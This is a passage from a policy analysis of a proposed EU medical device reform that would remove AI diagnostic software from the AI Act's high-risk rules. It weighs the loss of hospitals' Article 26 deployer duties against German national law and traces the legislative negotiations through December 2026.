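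The European Commission expects the reform to save more than €3 billion a year, but that figure includes simpler certification for all kinds of devices, and the AI change is only one part of it. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the reform consists of targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. That argument is hard to accept for the Annex I move, because the Omnibus offers an alternative.

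The consultation does not show broad public support for the move either. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 valid submissions (61%), and consumer organisations sent one. The European Commission reports that respondents favoured more consistency between device law and AI law, but that could mean either moving devices to Section B or keeping them in Section A and removing duplicate requirements.

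The manufacturers' main arguments do not apply to the hospital's duties under Article 26. Notified bodies do not assess hospitals, and a hospital's monitoring and log-keeping do not delay certification. Legislators could therefore accept all the manufacturers' arguments about overlapping requirements and still keep these duties.

### The missing deployer

The main objection of the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) is that the MDR has no concept of the deployer ("Betreiber"), and so none of the deployer's duties. If Article 26 stopped applying, nobody would clearly be responsible for organising human oversight, checking the input data, monitoring the software or reporting incidents.

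The MDR recognises "users" and "health institutions", and it places a few duties on hospitals. For example, hospitals must give patients with certain implants an identification card and record the identification numbers of the highest-risk implants. These provisions fall far short of replacing Article 26, but they show that the MDR can impose duties on hospitals, which makes it easier to add more.

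The Bundesärztekammer would accept legislators either dropping the move or writing Article 26 and the AI Act's technical requirements into the MDR itself. It rejects leaving these matters to the Commission because it considers human oversight too essential for secondary rules. It also objects to the phrase "take account of", since the Commission could take account of a requirement and still weaken it.

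If the legislators insist on the move, the association wants Article 5(8) changed to require the Commission to adopt the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight and the deployer's duties, so that patients keep the same protection. It also wants the move to take effect only once the new device rules are in force. Otherwise, if the reform took effect in 2027 and the Commission finished the AI rules for devices in 2030, manufacturers would have no AI-specific requirements for the two years after August 2028.

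Manufacturers do not want such a gap either. In its position on the reform, MedTech Europe (2026) lists the "timely inclusion of AI requirements" among the points legislators should strengthen. Even a company that would like fewer rules needs to know what they are when it designs software years before launch.

The TÜV-Verband makes a related argument about manufacturers. It represents Germany's TÜV inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned of a "Sektor-Exit", in which medical devices would leave the AI Act under cover of the MDR reform. TÜV organisations argue that existing product laws contain almost no requirements specific to AI.

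They are right about the text of the MDR. It requires software to be reliable, perform as intended and be secure against unauthorised access, and it requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors. But it contains nothing specific about the quality of training data and does not mention automation bias. The TÜV companies earn money from assessments, so they have a commercial interest in keeping requirements that need checking, just as manufacturers have a commercial interest in removing them. The doctors' interest is less obvious, because radiologists who own a practice would be deployers and would have to carry out the duties their association wants to keep.

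CPME is cautious for a different reason. It says EU legislation needs to be stable, and asks for more guidance for industry "without changing current frameworks". Hospitals also benefit from stable law. A hospital that appoints overseers and writes a monitoring policy for 2028 will have wasted some of that work if the duties are later removed, although most of it would be worth doing anyway.

The reform would also delete two MDR provisions on liability to harmed patients: Article 10(16), which requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for liability claims, and Article 11(5), which makes the EU representative of a foreign manufacturer jointly liable for defective devices. The Bundesärztekammer argues that if the EU weakens checks before sale, it should strengthen compensation afterwards. It cites the scandal over faulty breast implants made by the French company PIP, in which compulsory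 French insurance compensated victims in France but not those abroad.

Its point about non-EU manufacturers is weaker than it looks, because the new Product Liability Directive also lets patients claim against the manufacturer's importer or EU representative. But a right to compensation is worth little if the company is insolvent and uninsured, and the Directive does not require insurance.

### Whether national law would fill the gap

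Supporters of the move can reply that the EU has never regulated in detail how hospitals use devices. Member states do this, and doctors are already responsible for their diagnoses under professional law. Germany is a good test case because it has detailed rules for operators of medical devices.

| Article 26 duty | What would remain in Germany | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Device law and the operators' ordinance | Little |
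| Assign competent overseers | Rules on users' training; doctors' duty of care | Express duties to give overseers authority and support |
| Check the input data | Use only within the intended purpose | A specific duty to check that images suit the software |
| Monitor and suspend | A ban on using devices with dangerous defects | A duty to monitor the software's performance |
| Report incidents | Compulsory reporting of suspected serious incidents | Little |
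| Keep logs | Rules on patient records | A clear duty to keep the software's own logs |
| Inform staff | Employment law on new technology | Little |

The reply is therefore right about the general duties. German law may even be better than the AI Act at catching some oversight problems. The MDR's definition of an incident includes use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, so a display that repeatedly misleads radiologists could count as an incident even if the software does not malfunction.

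Medical device law is weakest on monitoring and logs. In the earlier example, the monthly share of mammograms tagged "normal" jumps after a scanner upgrade. Article 26 of the AI Act would require the hospital to monitor the software as its instructions direct, and to suspend its use if there were reason to think it posed a risk. The German ban on defective devices also applies once somebody recognises a dangerous defect, but it does not clearly require anyone to check the monthly figure that could reveal one.

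Professional law has the same limitation, because it usually deals with one radiologist's reading of one image after a patient complains. A court could ask whether a careful hospital would have monitored its software, but it would not have Article 26 as a benchmark.

Radiation protection law fills some of the gap because the Euratom Directive requires clinical audits of radiological procedures. National screening programmes also collect detailed results. An audit could compare the software's output with later cancer diagnoses, although the Directive does not require this. The Directive does not cover MRI, so a hospital could face more scrutiny for software that reads mammograms than for software that reads prostate MRI scans, even if both made equally serious errors.

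Outside Germany, protection would depend on each country's law. The MDR requires member states to encourage doctors and other users to report serious incidents, but whether they must report depends on national law. A country with weak rules could introduce its own duties for AI. A vendor that sells the same tool in 27 countries might then have to supply different logs and instructions in each, and industry usually wants EU law to prevent that kind of fragmentation.

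The loss would be limited, however, because Article 26 does not require hospitals to measure how many of the software's errors their readers catch, and many older tools in private hospitals would be exempt from it. Hospitals would still lose a common minimum for organising oversight. Those that already test their readers would carry on much as before, but those that do only what the law requires would have less reason to start testing.

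Moving the duties into the MDR could improve on the present law if legislators wrote them carefully. Hospitals would have one law and usually one authority to deal with. The duties could also cover software that a hospital develops for its own use, which the MDR already regulates but MDCG places outside the AI Act's high-risk tier. The Bundesärztekammer's wording would not cover this software, because it applies only to devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

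### A second way out through Rule 11

Some tools could fall outside Article 26 even if the MDR stayed in Section A. The reform would also loosen Rule 11, which sets the risk class of medical software, so more software could be class I. On MDCG's reading, ordinary class I software is not high-risk because it needs no notified body.

A drop from class IIb to IIa would make no difference, since both classes need a notified body. Cancer detection software is unlikely to fall to class I, because a wrong result can seriously harm the patient. A tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray is a more plausible candidate for class I. Fracture software is harder to classify, because a missed hip fracture is dangerous but a missed toe fracture usually is not.

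Lawyers disagree about whether self-certified software can be high-risk. If legislators loosened the rule, that question would start to matter for image-reading tools, because it could decide whether a hospital had any oversight duties for a particular tool.

Together, the two changes would leave a class I tool with no notified body, no AI Act requirements and possibly no AI-specific device rules. The proposed Article 5(8) covers only devices that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the Commission would not have to consider the AI Act's requirements when writing rules for a class I tool.

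### Where the reform stands

The Omnibus negotiators rejected the same move in May 2026 and kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules. But the device reform is a separate proposal, and the Commission did not withdraw it. On the day of the deal, Leander Vranken wrote in MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026) that the association would now press its case in the MDR and IVDR revision.

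The people deciding the device reform are also different from those who led the work on the AI Act. In the European Parliament, the public health committee (SANT) leads, and its rapporteur, the member who steers the text, is the German Christian Democrat Oliver Schenk. The internal market committee, which helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, gives only an opinion. In the Council, which represents the member states' governments, health ministers are in charge.

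The Council of the European Union's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), shows that the question was still open a month after the Omnibus deal. Several governments supported limiting how far the AI Act applies to devices, to create a single framework. Some wanted to expand the Commission's powers to set AI requirements for devices.

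According to the same report, governments questioned several of the powers the reform would give the Commission to change requirements by itself. Under Section B, almost all AI-specific protection would depend on the Commission using such powers. If governments accepted the move to Section B but cut the powers, even less would replace the AI Act's protections for devices.

SANT voted on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes. The TÜV-Verband responded the same day by warning that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests the committee kept the Annex I move in some form.

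Five days later the health ministers agreed on the Council's negotiating position, based on a compromise by the Irish presidency. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026) reports that Luxembourg welcomed the simpler rules but quotes no minister on AI. In its *Medizinprodukte* statement of 8 December, the TÜV-Verband welcomed some progress but criticised lower safety requirements for AI. This criticism suggests that the Council also favours a smaller role for the AI Act, but it does not show whether either institution would give hospitals any duties in return.

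Neither vote changes the law. The full Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027, and the two institutions then have to agree on a common text. For hospitals, the provisions to watch are the amendment to Annex I and the wording of Article 5(8), especially whether it mentions deployers.

If the Annex I move takes effect before 2 August 2028 and the final text contains no replacement, Article 26 will never apply to ordinary image readers. If the move takes effect later, hospitals will have to comply from August 2028, and the duties may then lapse.
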